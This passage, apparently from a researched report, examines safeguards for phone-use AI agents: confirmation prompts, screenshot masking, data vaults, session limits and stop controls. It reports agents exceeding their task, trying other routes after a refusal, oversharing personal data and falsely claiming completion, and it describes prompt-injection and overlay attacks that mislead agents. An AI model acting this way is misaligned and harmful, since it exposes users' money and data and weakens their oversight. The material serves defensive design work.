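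Messages get weaker protection. Google's help page says Gemini "aims to ask" before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address. After the user agrees, Gemini performs the action itself. The page doesn't mention deletions. Its lists are only examples, so Gemini may ask before deleting something, but Google doesn't commit to it. Deletions mattered little when Gemini operated only food and taxi apps, but they would matter more if it could use Outlook, which is already on Android's list of permitted apps.

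According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the browser agent aims to ask before it sends a message, submits a web form, schedules an event or modifies the user's data.

On Android, the assistant appears to stop at checkout because it was designed to, not because the system requires it. Google's guide to Computer Control says that an assistant "can" hand over control, for example to confirm a transaction. Android's permission dialog covers access to the app, not individual purchases. Another phone maker's assistant could therefore presumably press the order button itself.

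Google's descriptions of Gemini's behaviour also vary. In February, Google told app developers it had designed Gemini to "alert users" before a purchase. In a later security statement, Google said it designed Gemini to require confirmation. The help page still lists buying something without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes, which suggests that Android does not block every unconfirmed purchase.

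Google says it is building safeguards into Android for Gemini's actions, similar to those in Chrome. According to 9to5Google, Chrome checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. That check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, although some of Chrome's other checks do. A similar list on Android could reliably require confirmation before the agent opens a banking app. It would be less useful for a grocery app, where most taps are harmless but one places a £62 order.

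### What Doubao leaves to the user

Doubao's team has said that its assistant will not complete sensitive authorisations, such as payments and identity checks, for users, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Users have to complete those steps themselves. ByteDance also promised to adjust the assistant's abilities in certain scenarios after several popular apps restricted it, according to China Daily (2025).

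In tests by Zou and colleagues, Doubao refused to transfer money or delete emails. A refusal is safer than a confirmation prompt because the user can't approve the action by mistake, but it doesn't help someone who wants to delete 500 old newsletters. But when the user asked Doubao to forward the latest message, it sent a verification code to another contact without a warning.

These stops also seem to come from the assistant. Doubao holds a system permission to send taps to other apps, so Android itself would not normally prevent it from pressing a payment button.

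### Aura's critical nodes

Aura puts the gate below the assistant, in the operating system. It keeps a list of sensitive system calls, which are requests that software makes to Android. Zou and colleagues call them critical nodes, and they include:

- payments through a wallet, and premium-rate text messages
- writing to shared storage or changing a database
- reading contacts, location or call logs
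- installing apps or changing system settings
- sending data over the network.

When an agent makes one of these calls, Aura's Agent Kernel suspends the action and checks the origin of the data the agent wants to use. If text from a web page would fill in a payment's details, for example, the user has to approve it on a confirmation card.

Aura's checking model then reviews the action. If the user asked to call Mum and the agent is calling Mum, the action goes ahead. If the action is risky or ambiguous, Aura asks the user. This should reduce the number of prompts, but the model can also let a harmful action through without the user seeing it.

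The model can also mislabel a harmless action as high-risk, which led Aura to reject the action in one of its two failed routine tasks. One case is too few to estimate how often this would happen. Under Aura's design, a doubtful action should go to the user for approval, so a real user might have allowed the task to continue.

Zou and colleagues also propose a faster mode. Once a type of action has passed the check, later actions of that type run immediately while the model checks them in the background. If it finds a problem, Aura alerts the user and goes back to checking actions before running them. This mode would be a poor choice for payments and messages, because the alert would arrive after they had been sent.

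### Actions that miss the gate

A confirmation gate can stop only the actions it recognises. A tap carries less information than a function call because it specifies only a position on the screen, so the software has to find the button there and work out what it will do. A button marked "Continue" might open the next page or charge the card.

*OSGuard* (2026) is a set of tests for programs that check agents' actions. The checking program receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action. Before the agent acts, the program must classify the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. It needs all three inputs because a tap on "Buy" is correct if the user asked for groceries but wrong if they only asked for a price.

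Software also makes mistakes with function calls. Yan had a language model read developers' descriptions of agents' tools and sort the tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. Yan then simulated a rule that blocked every action of one type. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. When it sent uncertain cases to the user, the first figure fell to 11% but the second rose to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rates might be lower in ordinary use.

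An attacker can also disguise an action. Zou and colleagues installed a malicious app with accessibility access on a phone running Doubao. When the agent opened Gmail on its virtual display, the app covered the screen with a fake slow-network notice and a "Refresh" button, which the agent pressed. The app could then redirect the click to something else, such as confirming a subscription. The notice appeared only on the virtual display, so someone using the phone's main screen would not have seen it.

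A confirmation check based on button labels would probably let an agent tap "Refresh" even if the button starts a paid subscription. A payment provider that asks for a PIN would be more likely to stop the subscription, because the charge triggers the PIN request whatever the button's label.

### Prompts that leave out what matters

Suppose an agent has followed a planted instruction and changed the delivery address. A few steps later, a prompt asks the user to approve a £62 grocery order. The shop and the price are correct, so the user approves, and the food goes to a stranger.

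*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, which looks like what the user wanted.

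In one study, 80 volunteers were each asked to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
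| Exact details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of the overall effect may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. The statement didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests both with and without it.

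The details in a confirmation prompt also have to be true. An agent that has followed an attacker's instruction may describe its action wrongly, so Hossain and colleagues take the details from a separate record of what the agent did. Their system ties the approval to the exact file and recipient, and checks again if either changes. Android could do the same for a function call by recording its inputs. For an agent that works through the screen, the best record is probably the app's own checkout page, which is another advantage of Gemini's handover.

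If the user has given a clear rule, the system may not need to ask at all. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor without human reviewers, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked violations and anything it couldn't trace fully, the rate of harmful outcomes for one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. These results suggest that software should enforce a rule such as "send only the totals" where it can, and prompt the user when it can't settle a case. They don't show that software outperforms people, because the tests used different tasks from the human study.

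### Approval without checking

People who see many prompts may start to approve them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) quotes a security company's chief executive who says that agents' long tasks make the problem "exponentially worse", but it gives no measurements to support this. Kleidermacher and Liderman are Google executives arguing against European rules that would open Android to more agents.

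Better evidence comes from people who use agents to write software. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some users turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

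*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A phone assistant that stopped asking for confirmation because the user always said yes could therefore remove a check the user still wanted.

Even an alert user won't reject every harmful action. As a made-up example, suppose that 95% of harmful actions trigger a confirmation prompt and that users reject 80% of those. Out of 100 harmful actions, 5 go through without a prompt and users approve another 19, for a total of 24. Perfect detection would only reduce this to 20. If detection stayed at 95% but users rejected 90% of the actions they saw, about 14.5 would go through.

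An 80% rejection rate may be optimistic. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best prompt rejected 75.8% of harmful requests. In an experiment by Yan, people who had to approve every action rejected only 59.6% of those that went beyond the user's request. At that rate, about 43 of the 100 harmful actions would go through. But both studies used simulations, and people may be more careful with their own money.

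### Every step, risky steps or fixed limits

Yan's experiment compared three ways of asking for approval. Each of the 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and similar tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, including 7 that nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

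| | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142.1 seconds |
| A model chooses which actions need approval | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120.0 seconds |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 128.8 seconds |

Asking users to confirm only risky actions took less time than asking about every action, and it blocked almost as many unrequested ones. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to users for confirmation, so any that went through had been approved by users. A model that missed some would have done worse.

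The rules performed worst, which is surprising because the users wrote them. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when prompted. It is unclear why this group approved more than the others. Yan recruited some of its members separately, so the groups weren't fully randomized.

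This experiment is weak evidence about fatigue. The group with the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions, but each session lasted only about 11 minutes. Someone who answers 18 prompts every day for a year might behave very differently.

Prompts can also come too late to save the user any work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested agents that made mistakes during long tasks. They compared a single check at the end with checks timed using a model to minimise the expected time. The earlier checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. For a grocery order, the agent could ask which past order to repeat before spending several minutes filling the basket. The study examined how to correct mistakes efficiently, so its results don't show whether these checks would stop an attack.

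A fixed limit could replace several prompts with one. For example, the user might approve one order of up to £70 from their usual shop, delivered to their home today. Yan's rules had no such limits, so the experiment doesn't show how well limits would work. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs, according to Yan. Its user study had only 16 participants.

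A price limit wouldn't stop the agent from buying £70 worth of the wrong food. The limit should cover the whole task, because an agent that can't place a £100 order might place two £50 orders instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents look for another way to act after a refusal, and that they sometimes go beyond the task while staying within their permissions. The shop or the payment provider could enforce this limit more reliably than the agent's model.

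Unlike a payment, a message has no amount that indicates how much harm it could do, and a short text can do as much damage as a long one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer actions the user can reverse, such as writing drafts. For example, an agent could write a text to the user's flatmate about a grocery delivery and leave it unsent in the messaging app. The user would then see the flatmate's name and the exact wording before pressing send.

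## Limiting the personal data an agent sees and passes on

Asking users to confirm an agent's actions doesn't limit what the agent sees beforehand. If an agent drafts a text telling a flatmate when groceries will arrive, the user can check what the text reveals before approving it. But the agent had to open the grocery app to find the delivery time, and its model probably received a picture of the whole order page. Protecting personal data therefore also requires limits on what the agent sees and on what it passes to other apps and companies.

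### From the order page to the text message

For this message, the agent only needs to know from the grocery app that the delivery will arrive at 6 p.m. The page that shows the time may also show the home address, the last digits of the card and everything in the basket. The shop already has the address and card details it needs to deliver the order, so the agent doesn't have to read them.

If the agent works through the screen, all these details go to the model in the same screenshot. They may then stay in the model's context, the record of the task that the model works from at each step. When the agent opens the messaging app to find the flatmate, another screenshot may add other people's names and the first lines of their messages. An assistant with a memory feature may keep some of this for later conversations. The messaging app then sends whatever the agent types.

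Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAPED*, use the term "incidental visual privacy exposure" for personal data that an agent's screenshots capture but its task doesn't require. This exposure can happen without an attack on the phone. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a beach photo to Bob, and the agent's screenshots also capture other photos, recent contacts and message previews.

In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model could learn from such screenshots. They invented 50 users and recorded an agent doing tasks in 16 Android apps, with an average of 11.4 screenshots per task. They placed about seven to ten private details in each set of screenshots. Some were stated outright and others were only implied, for example by the icons of installed apps. GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the five models they tested, recognised up to 82.5% of the details,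 although another comparison in the paper gives 74.7% for the same model. When they asked it to build a profile of the user, it got up to 71.2% of the attributes right.

People were not good at judging this risk. Cen and colleagues showed 16 participants the screenshots and asked which kinds of information might leak. The models had correctly inferred the attribute in 32% of the cases that participants rated as low-risk or uncertain. Most of these cases involved attributes such as interests and occupation, which aren't stated on any single screen. The results show what a company could extract from the screenshots, but the study didn't examine what companies do with them. GPT-5-mini is also far from the strongest model available now, so the figures probably understate what is possible.

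### What Google does with Gemini's screenshots

Google processes Gemini's virtual screen in the cloud, as Li reported when the feature launched. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers published with it, the screenshots can include any information visible in the app. If the Keep activity setting is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots, and Google uses them to improve its services.

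Google gives no separate storage period for these screenshots in its section on screen automation. Its general rules for Gemini chats are as follows.

| | Keep activity on | Keep activity off |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit if the user chooses | 72 hours |
| Training Google's models | Yes | No, unless the user sends feedback |
| Human review | To improve services and for safety | For safety, and to deal with feedback |
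| Storage after review | Up to three years | Up to three years for feedback and the chats that go with it |

Deleting activity does not delete material that reviewers have already seen. Google disconnects that material from the user's account before outside reviewers see it, but this is weak protection for a screenshot of an order page, which may show the user's name and address.

Google treats some other recordings of the screen more cautiously. If a user shares their screen during a spoken conversation with Gemini Live, Google uses the recording to improve its services only if the user turns on a separate setting. For screenshots from automation, this use depends on the Keep activity setting. With Keep activity off, a user can still use some Connected Apps, the alternative to screen automation, but others, including Google Workspace, stop working with Gemini.

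When its Memory feature is on, Gemini may also use sensitive information from earlier chats to personalise its answers. The user can view, edit and delete the summary it keeps, or start a temporary chat that Gemini won't remember. These controls don't cover data that Gemini has shared with another company's app, because that company follows its own privacy policy.

Google advises people not to use screen automation for tasks that involve sensitive information, and to take control when they need to type passwords or payment details into the app. Google doesn't say on its help page whether Gemini stops taking screenshots while the user has control. The advice is also hard to follow for the grocery order, because the user may not know that the order page shows their address until the agent has opened it.

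All these rules apply after the screenshot has left the phone. Turning off Keep activity shortens how long Google normally stores the user's address, but Google still receives it. A limit on what the agent can see would protect the address even if Google changed its policy, a court ordered it to hand over its records, or someone broke into its servers.

### What Doubao promises

ByteDance has made stricter promises about storage. Doubao's team has said that the assistant takes screenshots only after the user gives it an instruction, uses the uploaded images only to understand the screen and plan its actions, and does not store them in the cloud. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), a translation of the assistant's white paper with commentary, reports that ByteDance uses original user data only to process requests and keeps it separate from training data.

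The white paper also describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that isolate code and data from the rest of the machine. If ByteDance runs the model inside one, its own administrators should find it much harder to read the screenshots. Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, but in its statement on Android security it mentions the system for background features such as Magic Cue, not for screen automation.

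Under the companies' stated policies, Doubao's users have better protection against storage and training than Gemini users who leave Keep activity on. Neither company's rules stop the model from receiving the whole order page, and users have to trust both companies' claims about what they delete.

### Screens that Android won't capture

An app's developer can keep a window with sensitive content, such as a bank balance or a PIN keypad, out of screenshots by applying an Android setting called FLAG_SECURE. Android also won't show the window on displays that aren't marked as secure. According to a comment in Android's source code, quoted in the Chinese developer post *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, the viewer may see a blank region instead.

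This limits what the agent sees without relying on the model's judgement or the company's privacy policy, but it covers a whole window at once. If the grocery shop marked its order page as secure, the agent's screenshot would omit the delivery time as well as the address and card. The agent would have to stop or ask the user to read the time out. To show agents the time but not the address, the shop would have to put them on different screens.

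FLAG_SECURE blocks screenshots of a window but doesn't protect the information in it. If a bank's app hides a login code this way but the bank also sends the code by text message, the agent can read it in the messaging app. An agent that uses the accessibility tree may also be able to read a protected window's text without a screenshot.

Some privileged permissions make the protection less certain. Zou and colleagues found that the part of Doubao that operates apps holds CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT, an Android permission for capturing protected windows, and they list such capture among the dangers of Doubao's permissions. An app with this permission can create a virtual display that Android treats as secure, so protected windows appear on it as normal.

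Yet FLAG_SECURE did block Doubao's screenshots in their tests, which is consistent with the Doubao team's statement that the assistant uses Android's normal screenshot interface and respects the flag. The most likely explanation is that Doubao has the authority to capture protected windows but its developers have chosen not to use it. If so, users are relying on the assistant's code instead of on Android, and an update or a security flaw could remove the protection without Doubao needing any new permission.

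### Masking the screenshot before it leaves the phone

A more precise method is to hide only the private information that the task doesn't need. Shen and colleagues' system, CAPED, is meant to do this on the phone before the screenshot goes to the remote model.

A small local model reads the user's request and lists what the agent will need, in the form {app, subject, type}. For the text message, the list might include the messaging app and the flatmate, with the type "person". CAPED also replaces names in the request with placeholders, since even "text Priya about the food" reveals personal information to the remote model. At each step, CAPED identifies the kind of screen, divides it into text, icons and images, and decides which of them to show. In a list of conversations, it might show the flatmate's row and mask the others.

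The grocery app is harder. A request to repeat the latest order doesn't name a particular item, so CAPED would give it the broadest type, "open", which the designers intended for tasks such as checking a recent order. That could uncover much of the order page, including the address. CAPED also treats unrecognised screens as public. If it had no entry for a small local grocer's app, it might upload the order page without masking anything.

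Shen and colleagues planted private details in 28 tasks and measured the weighted share of them that someone could infer from the screenshots when the agent succeeded. With no protection, the score was 0.766. Replacing private text alone reduced it only to 0.752 because photos and other visual clues remained. CAPED reduced it to 0.268.

CAPED also made the agent less capable. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of phone tasks, the agent completed 77 of 116 tasks without CAPED and 64 with it. The prototype ran on a computer connected to the test phone, so the study doesn't show how well the masking would run on the phone itself.

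Cen and colleagues tested a similar approach, using software that pixelates parts of the screen that are private and irrelevant to the task. They report that it reduced profiling by up to 58% for a performance loss of about 8%, but these two figures come from different versions. The 58% reduction was for the weakest model they tested, with a version that masked private details whether or not the task needed them. That version reduced the share of correct actions by 15% to 20%. The version that considered the task reduced the share of correct actions by only 6% to 10%, but its largest reduction in profiling was 46.6%, and its reduction for GPT-5-mini was 32.1%.

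Even with that version, GPT-5-mini could infer 47.2% of the profile. Masking works best on details with a clear place on the screen, such as a card number. It helps less with a basket of nappies and formula milk, because the agent may need to read the basket to reorder it.

If the whole model ran on the phone instead, no screenshot would have to leave the device. Fan, Niu and colleagues point out in *CORE* that local models complete fewer tasks because their capacity is limited. They propose splitting the work, with a local model helping to reduce how much of the screen the cloud model receives.

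### Data the agent gives away

An agent can also disclose data that it has good reason to have. Suppose the grocery app asks for a phone number so the driver can call, then shows an optional box for a date of birth and a banner offering coupons in return for the same number. The order needs only the phone number for the driver, but an agent trying to be helpful may fill in all three.

*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten imitation apps that recorded everything the agent typed, even in forms it never submitted. Five models attempted 300 tasks. The researchers checked whether each agent requested data it didn't need, entered data in unnecessary sign-up boxes, or filled in optional personal fields, and combined the results into a privacy score from 0 to 1.

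Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 82.8%, but only 47.2% with a privacy score of at least 0.7. Qwen 3.5 Plus did best on that combined measure, at 47.6%. All five models did worst on optional fields. In the imitation food delivery app, which had the most tempting sign-up boxes, the average score for resisting them was only 40%. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may be more careful. The apps were designed to tempt the agents, so these figures aren't estimates of how often agents overshare in real apps.

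No attacker was involved, and the simulated user approved every request for data. Tang and colleagues think the agents entered more data than the forms needed because they gave too much priority to completing the task, not because they misunderstood their permissions. Masking screenshots wouldn't fix this, since the agent already has the phone number and the form is part of an app it is allowed to use. A phone could instead require approval for each personal detail and each destination, so permission to give the driver a number wouldn't extend to the coupon banner.

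### Transfers between two permitted apps

The same problem arises when the agent moves information from one app to another. An agent with permission to use both the grocery app and the messaging app can pass data between them, even though Android's sandbox keeps them apart. It needs to do this to text someone the delivery time, but it could just as easily paste in the full receipt, which lists the address and a pregnancy test.

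Per-app permissions can't stop an agent from passing personal data between apps when its task requires access to both. If a user wants the agent to read a grocery app and write in a messaging app, removing either permission would make the task impossible, but keeping both lets anything the agent has read in the grocery app reach the messaging app.

Doubao leaked a seminar passcode this way in the test by Zou and colleagues, despite the memo's instruction to leave it out. Doubao needed access to both the memo and the messaging app, and it sent the message to the right person, so a dialog listing the apps or even the recipient would not have revealed the problem.

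Preventing the leak requires a rule about the data itself, such as "the delivery time may go from the grocery app to the flatmate, but nothing else may". An app function that gives the agent only a price and a time comes close to enforcing such a rule, because the agent has nothing else from the order to paste. If the agent needs more data, the phone has to track each piece of information after it leaves the app.

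### AOHP's vault

AOHP, the research version of Android by Zhao and colleagues, tries to let an agent use private data without reading it. It keeps private values in a vault, a protected store that only trusted system software can open. Suppose the user asks the agent to send their home address to a friend who is coming for dinner:

1. AOHP finds the address in an app, file or notification before the agent reads it. App developers can label sensitive fields, and AOHP uses detection rules for those without labels.
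2. It puts the address in the vault and gives the agent a typed placeholder, such as `<home-address:uuid>`, where the last part is a unique identifier. The agent can tell that this is a home address, but not which one.
3. The agent writes the message with the placeholder in it and asks a trusted part of the system to complete it.
4. That trusted software checks where the address came from, why the agent wants to use it and where it would go. It asks the user for approval if the rules require it.
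5. If the request passes, the trusted software types the real address into the message. The agent still has only the placeholder.

The trusted software can also compare, check or reformat private values. For example, it could check whether two orders went to the same address. If the result is private, the agent gets another placeholder.

AOHP combines this with taint tracking, which labels data by origin and keeps the label as the data is copied or changed. If the trusted software shortens the address to a street name, the street name keeps the label. Before AOHP displays, stores, submits or sends labelled data, it checks the label against its rules. This check matters because data can travel indirectly. An agent might save the address in a note, attach the note to an email and send the email an hour later, and the address should still have its label. The labels also record how the address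 reached the email.

For the message to the flatmate, AOHP could give the agent the delivery time as ordinary text and replace the address and card details with placeholders. If the agent then pasted the whole receipt, the exit check should stop it or ask the user.

Zhao and colleagues tested these protections on a payment app they built for the purpose, with its sensitive fields already labelled. AOHP passed all five checks.

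| What they checked | What AOHP did |
|---|---|
| Private details on the screen | Gave the agent placeholders for account, card, phone and transaction details |
| Ordinary actions | Allowed harmless buttons and files without extra approval |
| Sensitive actions | Asked for consent before transfers, payments and sharing of sensitive files |
| Requests outside the app's stated rules | Refused them without revealing the data |
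| Notices about transactions | Hid the private details and kept their labels |

These checks show that the parts of the vault can work together. They provide little evidence of how well AOHP would protect data in ordinary apps, whose developers mostly haven't labelled anything. In those apps, AOHP would depend on its detection rules, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many private details those rules miss. Their larger test used real apps, but they report only how well and how efficiently the agent completed tasks.

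A card number has a recognisable format, so rules can find it fairly easily. A passcode in the middle of a memo is harder to find because it could be any word. The products in a basket are harder still, since each one is harmless and only the combination reveals that someone is ill or pregnant. Stricter rules would catch more of this information but would also hide things the agent needs, such as the delivery time.

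The address must also be hidden again once the trusted software has typed it into a message, because the agent would otherwise see it in its next observation of the screen. This is easier with AOHP's structured description of the screen than with a screenshot. Zhao and colleagues leave the problem of apps that draw their interfaces in unusual ways to future work. They also acknowledge that people need approval requests that they can understand and that don't interrupt them too often.

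### Aura's labels and the user's release

Aura also uses taint tracking, but it labels untrustworthy data to keep it from influencing important actions, whereas AOHP labels private data to keep it from getting out. Aura treats information from the user or its own system agent as verified. It treats anything from a website, another company's app or the clipboard as tainted, along with anything the agent derives from it.

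Aura would label the delivery time as tainted because it came from the shop. If the agent tries to use tainted data in a sensitive action, such as a payment, Aura shows the user a confirmation card. If the user approves, Aura removes the label and the action can go ahead. This helps against prompt injection, because an account number planted in a product review could not be used in a payment without the user's approval.

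Aura's label is less useful for privacy because it does not indicate whether the data is secret. The seminar's passcode and date came from the same memo and would have the same label. If the user had typed the passcode into the request, Aura would have counted it as verified, although sending it to the wrong person would do just as much harm.

Aura has separate protections for private data. Before text goes to a cloud model, software on the phone searches it for card numbers, email addresses and national ID numbers, and a small language model looks for details with less regular formats, such as home addresses. If they find anything, the user can allow it, remove it or end the session. Aura also lets an app's agent contact only the web addresses on its approved list. This would stop a compromised grocery agent from sending orders to an attacker's server. But a messaging app must contact its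 own servers, so the list would not keep the passcode out of a message.

Aura's checking model, not its taint labels, stopped the seminar passcode from leaking. Without the memo's instruction, the model would have had to infer that the passcode was private. This single case doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

Both systems also rely on the user's approval, so the card would have to show the passcode, or at least show that the message contains one. Approval should cover only that message. If it permanently removed the label from the stored memo, the agent could later send the passcode to someone else without triggering the same check.

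## Session limits, activity indicators and stop controls

Permission to send one message can expire when the message is sent, but permission to operate a whole app needs some other end point. Computer Control therefore divides the agent's work into sessions. The agent can operate the grocery app only during a session, and needs a new session to use it again. During a session, the user may want to see what the agent is doing, take over, or stop it before it orders the wrong food.

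### From request to expiry

In the code that utzcoz examined in March, a session went through these stages:

1. The assistant requests a session and lists the target apps.
2. Android checks whether the user has already given lasting approval. If not, the session waits while the user answers the permission dialog.
3. Android refuses the session if the phone is locked or too many sessions are already open.
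4. Android creates the virtual display, and the assistant starts work. The user can take over for a while and then hand control back.
5. The assistant closes the session. Android also closes it if the assistant's process dies, and can end a session for its own reasons.

If the assistant crashes halfway through the shopping, the tapping stops and the basket stays half full. Force-stopping the assistant in the phone's settings should have the same effect, so it could serve as a crude emergency stop.

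The assistant decides when the task is finished, and it can be wrong. Google warns that Gemini may say it has completed a task when it hasn't. The opposite mistake is worse for security, because an assistant that fails to detect that the task is finished may keep its access. In utzcoz's account, the events that close a session don't include a time limit.

Android's newer interaction sessions and Tencent's cloud phones have a maximum time. A timer works even if an attacker has misled the agent, but it takes no account of the task. A ten-minute limit could cut off a slow grocery order at the checkout, but would leave the session open for eight minutes after an agent finished a two-minute task. It would be safer to end the session when the task finishes or the time runs out, whichever comes first.

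"Always allow" permission outlasts the session, so closing the session ends the agent's access only until the assistant requests another session. "Ask every time" is the better choice for someone who wants help with a single order.

### One session at a time

Google's current guide allows only one active session at a time, which makes the agent easier to supervise. If five sessions could run at once, as in the code from March, the user would have to find the right one before pressing Stop.

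The limit applies only to Computer Control. Gemini can also work through Connected Apps, and Google offers a separate agent for tasks in a web browser. A user with one Computer Control session on a phone could therefore have more than one agent working at once, some of them on remote servers.

### What each control stops

Gemini keeps working after the user closes the chat. The user can follow the task from a live notification, where "View progress" shows the virtual display. From there, "Take control" lets the user operate the app. The notification also has "Stop task", but in the chat the user has to press "Stop response" first.

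Gemini may also pause and ask the user to take control, for example to sign in, create an account or enter a password. Google says Gemini sometimes does this for steps it could normally handle itself.

The table shows how each control would likely affect a grocery order. Google doesn't describe all of these effects, so some entries are inferences from the code.

| Control | The agent's next tap | The grocery app | An order the shop has received |
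|---|---|---|---|
| View progress | Goes ahead | Keeps running | Stands |
| Take control | Should wait for the user | Stays open for the user | Stands |
| Stop task | Should not happen | Loses its virtual display, but the basket remains | Stands |
| Cancel an app function | Depends on the assistant | Gets a request to stop | Stands |

The effect of pressing "Stop task" depends on when the user presses it, because the agent works in a loop. If the model is still choosing its next tap, the latest screenshot has already reached Google's servers and can't be recalled, but the phone can discard the model's answer. If the phone has already delivered the tap, the grocery app will still respond to it.

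A stop control is more reliable if it works outside the model. Closing a Computer Control session removes the virtual display and its touchscreen, so the model cannot tap even if it tries to continue. Typing "stop" in a chat may fail if it depends on the model reading and following the message.

"Take control" is harder to enforce. In the code utzcoz read, letting the user's touches through to the app doesn't appear to block the assistant's own taps, so the assistant itself has to stop tapping until the user has finished.

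App functions give the user less to watch because they run in the background without a screen. The agent can ask Android to cancel a call, and Android does this automatically if the agent's process dies. By default, the app then has five seconds to respond before Android disconnects from it. A well-written `reorderGroceries` function could use this time to abandon an order it had not yet sent, but a badly written one could ignore the request. Cancelling the call would not recall an order that had already reached the shop's server.

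Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" during screen automation. This advice conflicts with the main advantage of a virtual display, which is that the user can do something else while the agent works. Few people will watch an agent compare groceries for five minutes, so most will need a signal that tells them when to look.

### Android Halo and the Agents page

One such signal could be a mark on the grocery app's home-screen icon, because Android's code gives the launcher, the app that draws the home screen, a list of the apps that an agent is operating. Google also previewed a more prominent indicator, Android Halo, on 19 May 2026.

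According to Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo*, Halo will show an agent's status at the top of the screen when the agent takes on a task, enters live mode or sends the user a message. The indicator will work with Gemini Spark, Google's proactive agent, and with "other supported agents". Android Authority reported in July that Sameer Samat, the head of Android, told an interviewer that agents could also use this space to get the user's input. *Google previews Android Halo for AI agents on Android* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that users will be able to respond without leaving their current screen. For the grocery order, the agent might ask which brand of milk to buy while the user is reading the news.

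The Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators* explains that Android already shows an icon when an app uses the microphone, camera or location, and that the user can tap it to see which app is responsible. Android counts microphone or camera use as active for up to five seconds after last registering it, so even a brief recording leaves a visible sign. The icon doesn't require the app's cooperation, because it depends on what the app accesses.

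Google hasn't said whether Halo will work in the same way. If it shows only agents that report their own activity, a malicious app with accessibility access could operate the grocery app without appearing there. A missing Halo icon therefore may not mean that no agent is active. Users may also be able to hide the icon. Android Authority's *Worried about status bar clutter with Android Halo?* (2026) reports a switch for this in a test version of Android. In that version, Halo required phones to have an unannounced feature called "Agent Task", so some phones may not support it.

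The Agents page, the empty settings page that Android Authority found in August, is meant to list agents with access to apps, even when they are idle. Halo would show agents that are working now. The page appeared under Privacy controls in the security settings of Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4, a test version of Android 17's second quarterly update. It may cover other companies' agents as well as Google's.

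Neither Android Halo nor the Agents page had a confirmed release by early December 2026. Technobaboy's *Google announces Android Halo* (2026) said in May that Google had rolled Halo out, but Google had only previewed it, and Android Authority still described it as unreleased at the end of August. Google released the finished QPR2 update on 10 November, according to *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026). HelenTech's *Google、Android 17 QPR2 を Pixel 向けに配信* (2026) highlights the update's new status-bar settings and protection against phone scams, not Halo or the Agents page. Google released more Android features on 1 December, and *Android's December Drop rolls out* (Diaz, 2026) leads with sharing by tapping phones together and tools for families. Google could have released either feature without much publicity, but for now Gemini's users can rely only on the live notification.

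### When the phone is locked

The code for Computer Control has allowed an agent to keep working after the phone is locked, but not to start while it is locked. To continue, the agent has to request a virtual display that stays unlocked. Android Authority found this option in October 2025, and utzcoz found it again in March.

*Android's most powerful app permission* (Vargas, July 2026) described a clearer warning that Google might add, telling users that a trusted app may be able to control what is on the screen while the phone is locked. The permission system was unfinished at the time. It remains unconfirmed whether phones now on sale show this warning, whether Gemini requests a display that stays unlocked, and what happens to a Gemini task when the user locks the phone.

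People lock a phone to keep others out, but also to stop what was happening on the screen. If an agent's virtual display stays unlocked when the phone is locked, the agent can keep using a grocery app, and could follow an instruction planted in a product review while the phone is in the user's pocket.

The power button could then mislead people. A user who sees the agent adding the wrong food might press the button, thinking that this stops everything. The screen would go dark, but the agent would continue with the order.

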